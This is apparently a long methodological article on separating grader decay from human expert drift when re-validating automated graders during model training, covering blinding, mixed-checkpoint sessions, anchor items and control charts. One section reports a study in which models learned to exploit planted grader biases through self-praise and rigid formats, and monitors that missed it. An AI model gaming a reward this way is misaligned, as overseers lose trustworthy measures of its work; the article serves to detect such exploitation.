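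The index can be high because later outputs are better, even if length and style don't reveal the checkpoint. Suppose that 60 of 100 late outputs are good, compared with 40 of 100 early ones. An expert who guesses "late" for every good output and "early" for the rest will be right about 60 late outputs and 60 early ones, again 120 of 200. This expert has recognised only quality, which is what the developers want.

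To check for this, the developers can calculate a − c separately for outputs with the same grade. In the example, the expert guesses "late" for all the good outputs, whichever checkpoint they came from, so the result is 0. If the experts can still tell early from late among outputs with the same grade, they are probably using some other clue. The check isn't conclusive, because a guess made during grading may have influenced the grade. Asking the experts for their reasons will help, since the developers would respond differently to "it was good" than to "it ended with a summary".

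### A blinded audit of reward hacking

In the study discussed earlier, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a grader and watched models learn to exploit them. To test whether people could reliably see the resulting shortcuts, five of the paper's authors each labelled the same 120 outputs from four training runs, blind and in random order. A third of the outputs came from before the model began exploiting the bias, a third from around that point and a third from afterwards.

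| Shown to the authors | Hidden from the authors |
|---|---|
| The question | The training step |
| The model's answer | Whether the answer came from before, around or after the onset |
| The type of task | The estimated step at which exploitation began |
| A definition of the shortcut to look for | The reward |
| | The predictions of automatic detectors |
| | The other authors' labels |

The five authors marked the shortcut as absent, emerging or dominant. Pairs gave the same label 85.1% of the time on average, and in 34 of the 35 cases that were not unanimous, the labels differed by only one level. This agreement shows that they applied the definition consistently, but they may still have shared expectations, since observer bias occurred in the clinical trials despite high agreement.

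The blinding also had unavoidable limits. The authors knew which shortcut to look for and presumably knew that it became more common during training, so a clear example would suggest that an output came from a late checkpoint. Standardising the style would have defeated the purpose, because the shortcuts included self-praise and a rigid three-part format. The published account of the audit reports no test of whether the authors could guess an output's training stage.

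Blinding can also make gradual changes harder to notice. Wang and colleagues point out that a single answer may look fluent, and a shortcut may become visible only when someone compares early and late checkpoints. In their tests of automatic detectors, two monitors that examined each sampled step separately raised no alarm in three of the six runs, while an agent that compared checkpoints detected exploitation in all six. An expert grading blind could likewise accept a stock closing sentence without knowing that it has spread to most of the late outputs. Once the blinded grades are final, developers can look for such patterns in a separate reading with the checkpoints revealed, and use what they find to improve the rubric without changing those grades.

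## Mixing outputs from old and new checkpoints in each session

Interleaving hides the checkpoint from the experts and also separates changes in their severity from the effects of training, which blinding can't do. If experts grade one checkpoint per session, they always grade later checkpoints at later dates, so any change in their severity over those weeks is confounded with training.

In the running example, the gap between the grader's scores and the experts' rises by 0.4 over five sessions. If the experts grew stricter by 0.075 per session, that would account for 4 × 0.075 = 0.3 of the rise, and the grader would account for the other 0.1. As explained earlier, we can't tell whether this has happened from the five gaps or from a larger sample.

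Now suppose that the fifth session also includes outputs from the first checkpoint. The experts grade old and new outputs with the same severity, s(5), so it cancels:

gap on new outputs − gap on old outputs = (b(5) − s(5)) − (b(1) − s(5)) = b(5) − b(1)

The two gaps in the fifth session now distinguish explanations that looked identical before.

| What changed since the first session | Gap on fifth-checkpoint outputs | Gap on first-checkpoint outputs |
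|---|---|---|
| Only the grader | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Experts by 0.3, grader by 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Only the experts | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The current version of the grader should score both sets, so that a change of version affects them equally.

### Three ways to mix checkpoints

Suppose a run has five checkpoints, the developers want grades for 200 outputs from each, and an expert takes ten minutes to grade each output. Without mixing, the experts grade 1,000 outputs, which takes about 167 hours.

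The simplest way to mix is to grade everything at the end:

1. At each checkpoint, the model answers the prompts (the questions or tasks in the test set), and the developers store the answers.
2. After the last checkpoint, they pool all 1,000 outputs and shuffle them, with a separate random order for each expert.
3. The experts grade in that order, over as many sessions as they need.
4. The developers look up the codes and calculate the gap for each checkpoint.

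When several experts grade the same outputs, giving each expert a separate order matters because with a shared order they would all reach the same outputs when tired. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) used a separate order for each of three annotators, who each scored 209 recordings of a voice assistant.

A rolling design gives results during the run:

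1. At each checkpoint, the developers generate more outputs than the current session needs. They choose some at random to hold back, before anyone has graded them.
2. In each later session, the experts grade 200 outputs from the newest checkpoint, shuffled together with 40 held-back outputs from earlier ones.
3. The grader scores all 240.
4. The developers subtract the gap on the held-back outputs from the gap on the new ones, which gives the change in the grader.
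5. They also compare the gap on the held-back outputs with the gap from that checkpoint's own session, which gives the change in the experts.

The experts see each held-back output only once, so they have no earlier grade of it to remember. The next section covers a separate method, in which experts grade identical outputs again.

A balanced order controls the sequence more tightly than shuffling does. It uses a Latin square, a grid in which every item appears once in each row and once in each column. Here is one for four checkpoints, A to D:

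| Round | 1st output | 2nd output | 3rd output | 4th output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each checkpoint appears once in every position. In this particular square, each one also comes directly after each of the others exactly once within the rounds. The procedure is:

1. The developers wait until all the checkpoints exist.
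2. They arrange the outputs in rounds of four, one from each checkpoint, in the order that the grid gives.
3. They repeat the grid until the session is full. Twelve repetitions make 192 outputs.
4. Different experts start on different rows.

With five checkpoints, the same balance takes ten rows. The experts shouldn't know the pattern, because anyone who recognised three outputs in a round could work out which checkpoint produced the fourth.

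| Design | First unconfounded result | Gradings | Expert hours | What to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint per session | Never | 1,000 | 167 | Nothing extra |
| Everything at the end | After the run | 1,000 | 167 | All outputs |
| Rolling, 40 held-back outputs per session | Second session | 1,160 | 193 | Held-back outputs |
| Rolling, 200 held-back outputs per session | Second session | 1,800 | 300 | Held-back outputs |
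| Balanced order | After the run | About 1,000 | About 167 | All outputs |

Only the rolling design gives developers results during training, when they can still stop the run or replace its grader. In the other two designs, grading cannot begin until the last checkpoint has produced its outputs, so developers can use the results only to choose a checkpoint for release or to improve the grader for the next run. Developers can also combine designs by using a balanced order within each rolling session.

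Old answers take up little storage if the developers keep them as text. Answers in one of the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues grew to an average of 5,778 characters, so 200 of them would fill little more than a megabyte. The weights of a model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 14 gigabytes. Keeping only the weights and generating the old answers later is also riskier, because an old checkpoint run on new software may not write the answers it would have written at the time. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), on managing reinforcement learning runs, recommends comparing model versions under matched conditions and cites evidence that reasoning scores change with sampling settings, prompt formatting and software.

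### How many outputs to hold back

If the difference between the grader's and the expert's scores has a standard deviation of σ from one output to the next, the comparison within a session has a standard error of

σ × √(1/new outputs + 1/held-back outputs)

If σ is 0.8, a little below the 1 assumed earlier, the standard error with 200 new outputs and 40 held-back ones is 0.8 × √(1/200 + 1/40), or about 0.14. With 200 of each, it is 0.08. If the grader's bias has grown by 0.3, that change is just over two standard errors from zero with 40 held-back outputs and nearly four with 200.

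With only 40 held-back outputs, the standard error would not fall below about 0.13, even with an unlimited number of new outputs. Splitting the same 240 gradings equally between held-back and new outputs would lower it to 0.10, but would raise the standard error of the newest checkpoint's own gap from 0.057 to 0.073.

If the held-back outputs in each session come only from the previous checkpoint, the developers have to add up four comparisons to measure the change from the first checkpoint to the fifth. Four independent errors of 0.14 combine to 0.28. Including outputs from the first checkpoint in every session lets the developers measure the total change directly, with an error of 0.14, but they have to hold back 160 of those outputs at the start.

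Adding the 200 first-checkpoint outputs that the experts graded in the first session would enlarge the comparison, but it could make a change in the experts look like a decline in the grader. Suppose the grader hasn't changed and the experts have become 0.3 stricter. In the fifth session, new and held-back outputs both show a gap of 0.4, so the difference is correctly zero. Pooling the 40 held-back outputs with the 200 early ones, whose gap was 0.1, gives the first checkpoint an average gap of 0.15. The grader would then seem to have decayed by 0.25.

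Drug researchers are also tempted to reuse earlier data in platform trials, where new treatments join a trial already under way and share its control group. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, distinguish control patients who joined alongside a new treatment from those who joined before it. Pooling the two groups can bias the result if patients, standard care or the assessment of outcomes changed in the meantime. A regression can use the earlier patients if another treatment ran through both periods, because that treatment's results help show the trend over time. In one example with equal groups, this reduced the variance of the estimated control result by 25%. The method is reliable only if the trend is the same for every treatment. In a grading campaign, any change in the experts' strictness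 would have to be the same for outputs from every checkpoint.

Pooling sessions is riskier when the mix of old and new outputs changes between them. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* warns that time trends are a particular problem when the ratio of treated to control patients varies during a trial. Developers who plan to pool sessions should therefore keep the share of held-back outputs constant, or compare old and new outputs within each session before averaging the differences.

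### Using the same prompts at every checkpoint

Mixing removes the effect of the experts' shared severity, but it does not correct for a change in the prompts. Suppose a grader over-scores answers to hard prompts by 0.5 and answers to easy prompts by 0.1. Its average bias is 0.3 when half the prompts are hard and 0.42 when 80% are. If the prompt set were harder at the fifth checkpoint, the grader would seem to have got worse even though it hadn't changed.

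Mahmoud and colleagues used a fixed set of 300 test prompts per subject to measure how often their graders gave undeserved credit. They wanted to know whether answers that met more of the rubric also contained more false claims. Even with fixed prompts, pooling all prompts and checkpoints was misleading because it made the two seem unrelated or even negatively related.

In an invented example, answers to an easy prompt go from meeting 70% of the rubric with one false claim at the earlier checkpoint to meeting 80% with two at the later one. Answers to a hard prompt go from 30% with five false claims to 40% with six. On each prompt, false claims increase with the rubric score. But when the data are pooled, the answers with high rubric scores have few false claims, because they come from the easy prompt. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

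Subtracting each prompt's average across checkpoints from its values solves this by leaving only the changes during training. On 200 prompts and eight checkpoints, meeting the rubric then had a correlation of +0.18 with the number of false claims, +0.42 with the total number of claims, and close to zero with the share of claims that were false. The extra false claims therefore seem to have come with longer answers that made more claims, both true and false.

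In a campaign, the equivalent is to compare a new and an old answer to the same prompt and average the differences. This also makes the comparison more precise. If the grader–expert differences on two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of r, n pairs give a standard error of σ × √(2(1 − r)/n). With 200 pairs and an r of 0.5, the standard error falls from 0.08 to 0.057, the same reduction as from doubling the number of outputs. The held-back outputs can be second answers from the old checkpoint to prompts in the main set.

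The model must not train on these prompts, or its answers to them will stop being typical. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on chat models improved and released in repeated rounds, kept its evaluation prompts separate from all training prompts.

### Evidence from classroom videos

No published experiment appears to have compared mixed and unmixed sessions for training checkpoints. The closest evidence comes from a study of scoring videos of school lessons. Mashburn, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Observation Length and Presentation Order*, used 141 lessons of 40 minutes from 47 teachers. They randomly assigned eight trained raters in pairs to four viewing conditions. One pair watched each lesson as two 20-minute halves in order, and another watched the halves of all the lessons shuffled together. The raters scored three aspects of teaching on a 7-point scale. Reliability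 in the table is the generalizability coefficient, which has a maximum of 1.

| | Correlation between halves, in order | Correlation between halves, shuffled | Reliability, in order | Reliability, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Instructional support | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Classroom organisation | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Raters who had just scored the first half of a lesson tended to give the second half a similar score. Shuffling the order significantly weakened this carry-over for all three aspects. Reliability was higher with shuffling, but not significantly, and shuffling made no clear difference to how well the scores predicted students' test results.

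Both raters who watched in order also became noticeably stricter about emotional and instructional support over the scoring period. The pair who watched shuffled videos gave similar scores at the beginning and end. Shuffling may not explain this difference, because it spreads a rater's drift across teachers but has no obvious way of stopping it. With only two raters in each condition, the difference may come from the raters themselves. The two pairs averaged 4.72 and 5.51 for classroom organisation on the same lessons.

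Jentsch, Senden and colleagues (2025), in *Using Generalizability Theory to examine the effects of presentation order*, avoided that weakness by using the same four raters in both conditions. For each of 30 Norwegian mathematics and science lessons, one rater scored both halves in order and two others scored one half each. The assignment was balanced, much as in a Latin square, so that raters scored first and second halves equally often. Average scores hardly differed between the conditions. But differences between classrooms explained 24% to 31% of the variation in scores when different raters scored the two halves, compared with 3% to 20% when one rater scored both in order. The study was small, and some of that improvement may come from having two raters per lesson instead of one.

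The carry-over finding seems most likely to apply to checkpoints. An expert who grades one checkpoint all day may form an impression from the first dozen outputs and apply it to the rest.

### Contrast and drift within a mixed session

Mixing can create contrast effects of its own, but shuffling the outputs removes much of this bias. In a random order, old and new outputs are equally likely to follow a strong answer, so any effect of the preceding output is the same for both groups and cancels when developers compare them. The gap on held-back outputs may still widen from session to session as the outputs around them improve. Developers would be right to read this as a change in the experts, and it would not affect the comparison with new outputs.

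Assimilation can do more harm in a mixed session than in a session with a single checkpoint, where it hardly changes the average. If the previous grade makes up 30% of each new one, as in the earlier example, a true difference of 0.8 between two checkpoints would shrink to 0.56 in the experts' grades. An accurate grader would then seem to have become 0.24 too generous. Developers can test for this by checking whether each grade depends on the one before it.

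Mixing also doesn't stop experts from drifting within a session. Suppose an expert becomes steadily stricter, by a total of 0.2 over 240 outputs. If the 40 held-back outputs came last, the expert would grade them 0.1 more strictly than the new ones on average, which would hide 0.1 of grader decay. Shuffling reduces this bias to a chance imbalance of about 0.01. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports that learning or fatigue probably affected its own raters, and suggests including each item's position in the analysis.

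A change in how the experts judge outputs is harder to deal with when it affects only some of them. If the experts have come to dislike a stock phrase that only the new outputs contain, they will mark those down but not the held-back ones. The comparison will then appear to show that the grader has decayed, even if it is scoring exactly as the rubric requires.

### Side-by-side grading

The side-by-side comparisons described in the previous section also remove the effect of severity, because a strict expert is strict about both answers in a pair. *CharacterFlywheel* describes comparing each new model with the previous version this way before release. These comparisons can also reveal grader decay. If the grader picks the newer answer in 90% of pairs and the experts pick it in 60%, the grader is probably rewarding something the experts don't value.

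Comparing answers also seems to make people more consistent. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators mark errors in translations shown one at a time and side by side. When the same error occurred in both translations of a Chinese text, the translators marked the same words 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time when they saw them side by side. Agreement between translators rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English to German, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Choosing the better translation without marking errors cost about a third less than marking them one translation at a time, but agreement improved only slightly.

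However, preferences don't give an absolute pass rate. If experts prefer the fifth checkpoint's answer in 70% of pairs, the share of acceptable answers might have risen from 20% to 40% or from 80% to 95%. A medical model might be ready for use in the second case but not in the first. In machine translation, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* that relative preferences make long-term improvement difficult to track. The number of possible pairs also grows with the square of the number of systems, as *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) notes, so five checkpoints make 10 pairs and 20 make 190. The main annual translation evaluation later switched from rankings to absolute scores.

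Experts can also see several outputs together and still score each one on an absolute scale. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with professional translators, who scored Japanese translations from 0 to 100. Showing three translations at once instead of one reduced the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average disagreement between two translators from 20 to 17 points. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a score by only about half a point, equivalent to 0.02 on a scale from 1 to 5.

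But the number of translations on the screen affected the scores much more. With three instead of one, the best system's average rose from 80.4 to 83.2, and the worst system's rose from 58.0 to 64.5. If developers switched to this layout partway through a campaign, the experts would therefore seem more lenient, and the gap between strong and weak checkpoints would seem to shrink.

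## Grading the same outputs again to measure drift

Developers can measure drift directly by having experts grade the same outputs again and comparing the two sets of grades. These outputs, called anchor items, don't change between sessions, so a consistent difference between the two sets of grades must come from the experts. Held-back outputs can also show how the experts have changed, but less precisely, because developers then have to compare grades of different outputs.

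### Trend scoring in examinations

Examination bodies call this trend scoring and use it to keep results comparable from one year to the next. One example is TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science that repeats some questions every four years. Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues (2024), in *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS*, describe the procedure:

1. For each repeated question that needs human scoring, the organisers keep 200 students' responses from the previous test, along with their scores.
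2. An online system gives these responses to the current scorers as part of the main scoring.
3. Everyone who scores the repeated questions takes part, and the software normally divides the old responses equally among them.
4. The organisers compare the new scores with the original ones.

In a separate check, two people independently score 200 current responses to each question. This shows how often scorers disagree when no time has passed, which the organisers need to know to interpret disagreement across four years.

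According to the TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *Trend Scoring Reliability for the Constructed Response Items*, Bahrain's scorers in 2015 gave fourth-grade mathematics responses the same score as before 98% of the time on average, but only 82% of the time on one question. Developers should check agreement on each rubric criterion separately, since a high average can hide a criterion that experts now read differently.

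The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) also uses trend scoring in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national school test. For questions with two or three possible scores, NCES expects agreement between old and new scores to be within 8 percent of the agreement between two scorers at the previous test, and kappa should be above 0.7. For questions with four to six possible scores, the thresholds are 10 percent and 0.6. A lower kappa prompts an investigation.

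A yes-or-no rubric criterion resembles the simpler questions, but deciding whether a long medical answer meets it is much harder than scoring a child's short response. Experts may therefore miss these targets even without drift, so developers should base their own targets on how closely experts agree in the first session.

### How the choice of anchor items can create false drift

Developers may want equal numbers of anchor items at each grade so that rare grades are well represented. But if they then only compare the average grades from the first and second rounds of grading, they may find drift where there is none.

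*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025), an Educational Testing Service report, illustrates this with three invented sets of 100 responses, with each response scored 1 or 2. The sets differ only in how many responses received each score the first time.

| First scores of the chosen responses | First mean | Second mean | Apparent change | Paired t-statistic |
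|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ones and 50 twos | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 ones and 90 twos | 1.9 | 1.5 | −0.4 | −6.83 |
| 80 ones and 20 twos | 1.2 | 1.5 | +0.3 | 4.66 |

In all three sets, of the responses that first got a given score, half get a 1 the second time and half get a 2. The scorers therefore behave identically, yet a paired test shows no drift in the first set, much stricter scoring in the second and much more lenient scoring in the third.

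The cause is regression toward the mean. Because every grade contains noise, outputs with low grades are more likely than others to have been graded too low by chance. Their grades therefore tend to rise the second time, and high grades tend to fall for the same reason. These changes cancel in a random sample, but not in a sample with too many low or high grades.

The scores in the table are pure noise, and equal numbers of each score happen to match how often the scores occur, which usually isn't the case. Suppose that 80% of the first checkpoint's outputs deserve to pass, and that experts give the wrong verdict on a random 10% of outputs in each session. They will pass 74% of the outputs in the first session. If they grade everything again, they will pass 35% of the outputs they first failed and 88% of those they first passed, so the overall pass rate will still be 74%.

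With 50 failed and 50 passed outputs as anchor items, however, the pass rate rises from 50% to about 61%. The experts seem to have become 11 percentage points more lenient, and the change would be significant in a paired test more often than not. Developers who corrected for this would be adjusting for a change in the experts' grading that hadn't happened.

The selection also affects agreement. In the same example, the first and second verdicts match for 82% of a random sample but only 77% of the balanced one. That difference would be most of the allowance NCES gives its simpler questions. An earlier report from the same organisation, *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022), also found that selection can distort exact agreement. It says this problem arises whenever one group of raters, or a scoring engine, scores a set of papers and a different group then evaluates a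 selected sample.

The way outputs are selected can also distort the comparison between grader and experts. Suppose developers send the experts equal numbers of outputs at each of the grader's scores. At an early checkpoint, where high scores are rare, the sample will contain too many outputs that the grader over-scored by chance, so the gap between the grader's scores and the experts' will be too wide. At a late checkpoint, where low scores are rare, the gap will be too narrow. The selection alone would make the gap shrink during the run, which could hide the fact that the grader was getting worse.

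### Allowing for regression toward the mean

The simplest solution is to choose the anchor items at random from the first session's outputs, preferably before anyone grades them. In simulations by Donoghue and Sgammato, the paired test kept its false-alarm rate under control when the sample had the same mix of scores as the original set, but the rate was far too high when the sample had equal numbers of items at each score.

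A random sample may contain too few rare grades to show what went wrong with them. NAEP therefore uses a mixed design, in which some responses represent the original distribution and others ensure enough cases at each score. For designs like this, Donoghue and Sgammato recommend a comparison that uses second grades from the first session:

1. In the first session, a second expert independently grades some of the outputs.
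2. In the later session, the experts grade the anchor items again.
3. The developers sort both sets of outputs by their original first grade.
4. At each first grade, they subtract the average second grade from the average re-grade.
5. They weight each difference by the share of all first-session outputs that had that first grade, and add up the results.

Regression toward the mean affects the second grades and the re-grades equally, so it cancels out. The table below continues the pass-or-fail example, except that the experts are stricter in the later session.

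| First verdict | Share of first-session outputs | Passed by second expert, first session | Passed on re-grading, later session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 26% | 35% | 25% |
| Pass | 74% | 88% | 80% |

The weighted change is 0.26 × (−0.10) + 0.74 × (−0.08) = −0.085, so the experts' pass rate has fallen by 8.5 percentage points. In a simple before-and-after comparison of 50 failed and 50 passed outputs, the pass rate would rise from 50% to 52.5%, which would wrongly suggest that the experts had become slightly more lenient.

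To test the change for significance, the developers divide it by its standard error:

z = Σ wₖ(rₖ − mₖ) / √(Σ wₖ²sₖ²)

Here wₖ is the share of first-session outputs with first grade k, mₖ is their average second grade, rₖ is the average re-grade, and sₖ is the standard error of rₖ − mₖ. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If each percentage in the table is based on 50 grades, the standard error is about 6 points, so the shift of 8.5 points would not be significant. The developers would need nearly four times as many grades to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

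Donoghue and Sgammato tested this statistic on simulated scores with two to five categories and between 50 and 1,000 responses. It gave false alarms about 2% of the time under every selection design, below the intended 5%, and detected real changes 79% of the time on average. However, except in cases where only the consistency of scoring changed, the smallest shift they simulated was half a standard deviation of quality. The average is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would detect a smaller drift with 100 anchor items.

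In a small group of experts, who re-grades each output also matters. Experts who re-grade outputs they graded before will probably repeat some of their personal leanings, so their grades will regress less toward the mean than a colleague's would. If a different expert gave the second grade in the first session, a different expert should also do the later re-grading.

### Correcting the running example

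In the running example, the gap between the grader's and experts' means rises from 0.1 to 0.5 over five sessions. Suppose that the developers chose 100 anchor items at random from the first checkpoint and that the experts score them 0.3 lower in the fifth session than in the first. The change in the grader's bias is then

change in b = change in gap + change in s = 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1

Three-quarters of the apparent decay was drift in the experts.

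The correction has its own uncertainty. If the noise in a single grade has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average change on n anchor items has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/n). A shift must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% significance level.

| Anchor items | Standard error of the shift | Shift detectable with 80% power | Expert hours per session |
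|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 17 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 33 |

The hours are based on ten minutes per output, as before. With 100 anchor items, the drift of 0.3 is more than four standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The remaining 0.1 is much less certain. If the difference between grader and expert on one output has a standard deviation of 0.8, the rise in the gap has a standard error of 0.08. Combining this with the correction's standard error of 0.07 gives a total standard error of √(0.08² + 0.07²), or about 0.11. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the grader is roughly −0.1 to 0.3, so the grader may have decayed substantially or not at all. Detecting a change of 0.1 with 80% power would take about nine times as much grading.

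The same calculation can detect a failing grader even when the gap stays flat. In the earlier masking example, the anchor items would show that the experts had become 0.3 more lenient, so the grader's bias must have grown by about the same amount, which is nearly three standard errors.

Correcting for drift adds noise to the estimate, so it isn't always worthwhile. In this example, if the experts' true drift is less than about 0.07, the correction will typically add more error than it removes. The correction also works only if the same experts re-grade the anchor items and grade the new outputs, in the same proportions. Otherwise the measured shift may come mostly from an expert who graded few of the new outputs.

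Examiners have tested a similar correction when equating tests, which means adjusting scores so that different versions are comparable. Kim, Walker and McHale (2008), in *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests*, found that linking versions through re-scored responses produced about as much error as comparing equivalent groups of test-takers. A re-validation campaign can't use equivalent groups, because each checkpoint is supposed to differ from the last.

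### When experts remember an output

Experts who recognise an anchor item may repeat their earlier grade, which would make the measured drift too small. If they do this for 40% of the items, a real shift of 0.3 will appear as 0.18. In the running example, the developers would attribute the remaining 0.22 of the rise, about two standard errors, to the grader and might conclude that the grader had decayed.

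Direct evidence on how often this happens seems to be lacking, but METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study of AI-written code, acknowledges the risk. Four maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and nobody told them which were which.

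The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written patches, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time therefore received an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%. On average, the pass rate under automated tests was 35 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate before this adjustment and 24 points higher after it. About a third of the apparent gap therefore came from maintainers rejecting work that their own projects had once accepted.

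METR notes that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human-written patches. If this made them more willing to accept those patches, the 68% acceptance rate was too high and the adjusted gap was too large. METR also measured the maintainers' strictness only once, so to measure drift, the maintainers would have to review the same patches again in a later round.

Developers can reduce the effect of memory by leaving out striking outputs. They can also have experts re-grade outputs that a colleague graded first. Differences in severity between the experts cancel if each one passes on as many items as they receive, but the drift estimate is less precise because two experts' grades differ more than one expert's grades across two attempts. Memory doesn't affect held-back outputs, so they provide a useful check. If the experts seem to have drifted by 0.3 on held-back outputs but only 0.18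 on anchor items, memory is a likely explanation for the gap.

### Faults that early outputs don't contain

Neither anchor items from the first checkpoint nor held-back outputs can reveal a change in how the experts judge something that only later outputs contain. If the experts gradually start deducting an extra 0.3 for self-praise, which the early outputs lack, the correction still attributes the whole 0.3 to the grader.

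The quality of the anchor items also affects the measured drift. If the experts' scores begin to bunch towards the middle of the scale, using only weak anchor items would make the experts seem more lenient, even though they were becoming stricter with the strong outputs from late checkpoints.

Developers can reduce both problems by adding anchor items from each new checkpoint. If the experts grade the same outputs from the fourth checkpoint in the fourth and fifth sessions, the developers can see whether the experts' view of self-praise has changed. A fault that first appears at the fifth checkpoint has no earlier grades, so developers can't detect drift in how experts grade it until the sixth session.

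Replacing all the anchor items every time would make the long-term comparison less precise. With 50 items per session, each session-to-session shift has a standard error of 0.10, and adding four of them gives a standard error of 0.20 for the whole campaign. Re-grading the same 50 items from the first checkpoint in the fifth session gives 0.10. A reasonable compromise is to divide 100 anchor items into two halves:

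- The first half is a random sample from the first checkpoint and returns in every session, or in every second session if the experts begin to recognise it.
- The second half comes from the most recent checkpoints, and each item retires after one or two re-grades.

Someone also has to decide how to apply the criteria to new types of output. According to an older NAEP account, its staff add notes to the scoring materials when they meet a new type of response, so that later scorers treat it the same way. If the developers change the rubric itself, the experts have to regrade the anchor items under the new one to provide a new baseline.

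### Reference grades and an expert's own earlier grades

The developers can compare a re-grade with the expert's own earlier grade to see whether the expert's grading has changed. They can also compare it with a reference grade that a panel has agreed on to see how far the expert is from the panel's standard.

Suppose a panel decides that an output deserves 3.5, and an expert gives it 3.2 in the first session and 3.5 in the fifth. The expert has become 0.3 more lenient, but was too strict at first and now matches the panel's reference grade. Developers who want to know whether the expert has changed should correct for the 0.3, while those who want to know whether the expert is accurate now should use the fifth-session grades as they are.

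Reference grades let the developers make both comparisons. They also help when an expert leaves, because the replacement has no earlier grades but can still grade outputs that the panel has scored. The American testing programme studied by Measurement Incorporated used expert-scored responses in this way.

The panel is expensive because several specialists have to grade each output and settle their differences. It can also be wrong, and a panel that is 0.2 too strict will make accurate experts look 0.2 too lenient. This error doesn't affect the measurement of drift as long as the panel's grades stay fixed, because it is the same in every session. If the panel meets again to grade new items, its standard may have moved, so it should re-grade some of its old ones.

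### Control charts

Factories use control charts to tell whether a process has changed or is only varying by chance. In a grading campaign, the chart would show the average change in the anchor items' grades at each session, with limits three standard errors on either side of zero. With 100 anchor items the limits are ±0.21, and a point outside them prompts an investigation.

The baseline should be the first session. If the experts become stricter by 0.075 each session, each change is only about one standard error, so a chart of session-to-session changes would probably never raise an alarm. Measured from the first session, the shifts are −0.075, −0.15, −0.225 and −0.3, and the third is already outside the limits. A running-sum chart, which adds up successive deviations from the baseline, also makes small but persistent shifts visible.

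Limits of two standard errors would detect drift sooner but cause more false alarms, and each session adds another chance of one. Running a 5% test on 20 independent datasets with no drift would give a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm. The problem is smaller in a campaign of five sessions than in a system that checks for drift after every grade.

Li measured false alarms in continuous monitoring of a language-model judge. The usual practice is to repeat an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores whenever a new score arrives. On chatbot answers, this gave false alarms in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing changed. A running-sum method called Page–Hinkley, with carefully calibrated limits, gave false alarms in only 8% of such runs, but it also detected a real change of model version in only 8% of runs.

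Li's own alarm works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. Each bet, placed before a re-score, is that the judge's difference from a stored human label has moved away from its original average. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the stake doesn't grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the developers check. In the same comparison, this method gave false alarms in 3% of runs and detected the version change in 97%.

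### Deciding which side has drifted

Li's main purpose was to find out whether a product or its judge had changed. The method runs two alarms at once. One monitors the judge's scores for the product's new outputs, and the other monitors its scores for anchor items with stored human labels, which a change in the product cannot affect. The verdict depends on which alarm comes first:

- If neither alarm sounds, the verdict is that nothing has drifted.
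- If the anchor alarm sounds first, alone, or within a fixed waiting period after the product alarm, the verdict is that the judge has drifted.
- If only the product alarm has sounded by the end of the waiting period, the verdict is that the product has become worse.

The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, so the product alarm may go off first. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt and used a waiting period of 300 outputs, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries.

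The method failed when there were too few anchor items. In another test on chatbot answers, Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. No run wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product with 200 anchor items and a re-score after every fifth output, but 98 of 120 runs did with 50 anchor items and a re-score after every twentieth.

In a re-validation campaign, it is the experts' standard that may have moved, rather than the judge's, and the shift would affect the gap between the experts and the grader rather than the product's scores. Using too few anchor items is still dangerous. Suppose the experts become 0.3 stricter and the grader doesn't change. The gap widens by 0.3, nearly four times its standard error of 0.08, so the developers will almost certainly notice. But with only 25 anchor items, they would miss the experts' shift more than 40% of the time and would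 then probably blame the grader.

Other parts of Li's method are harder to transfer. A language model can re-score the same item any number of times without remembering it, but an expert can't. Li's rule also gives a single verdict, and it attributes the drift to the judge if both sides have drifted. Both may well have drifted in a campaign, so an estimate such as "0.3 from the experts and 0.1 from the grader", with its standard error, is more useful.

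### Telling experts that they have drifted

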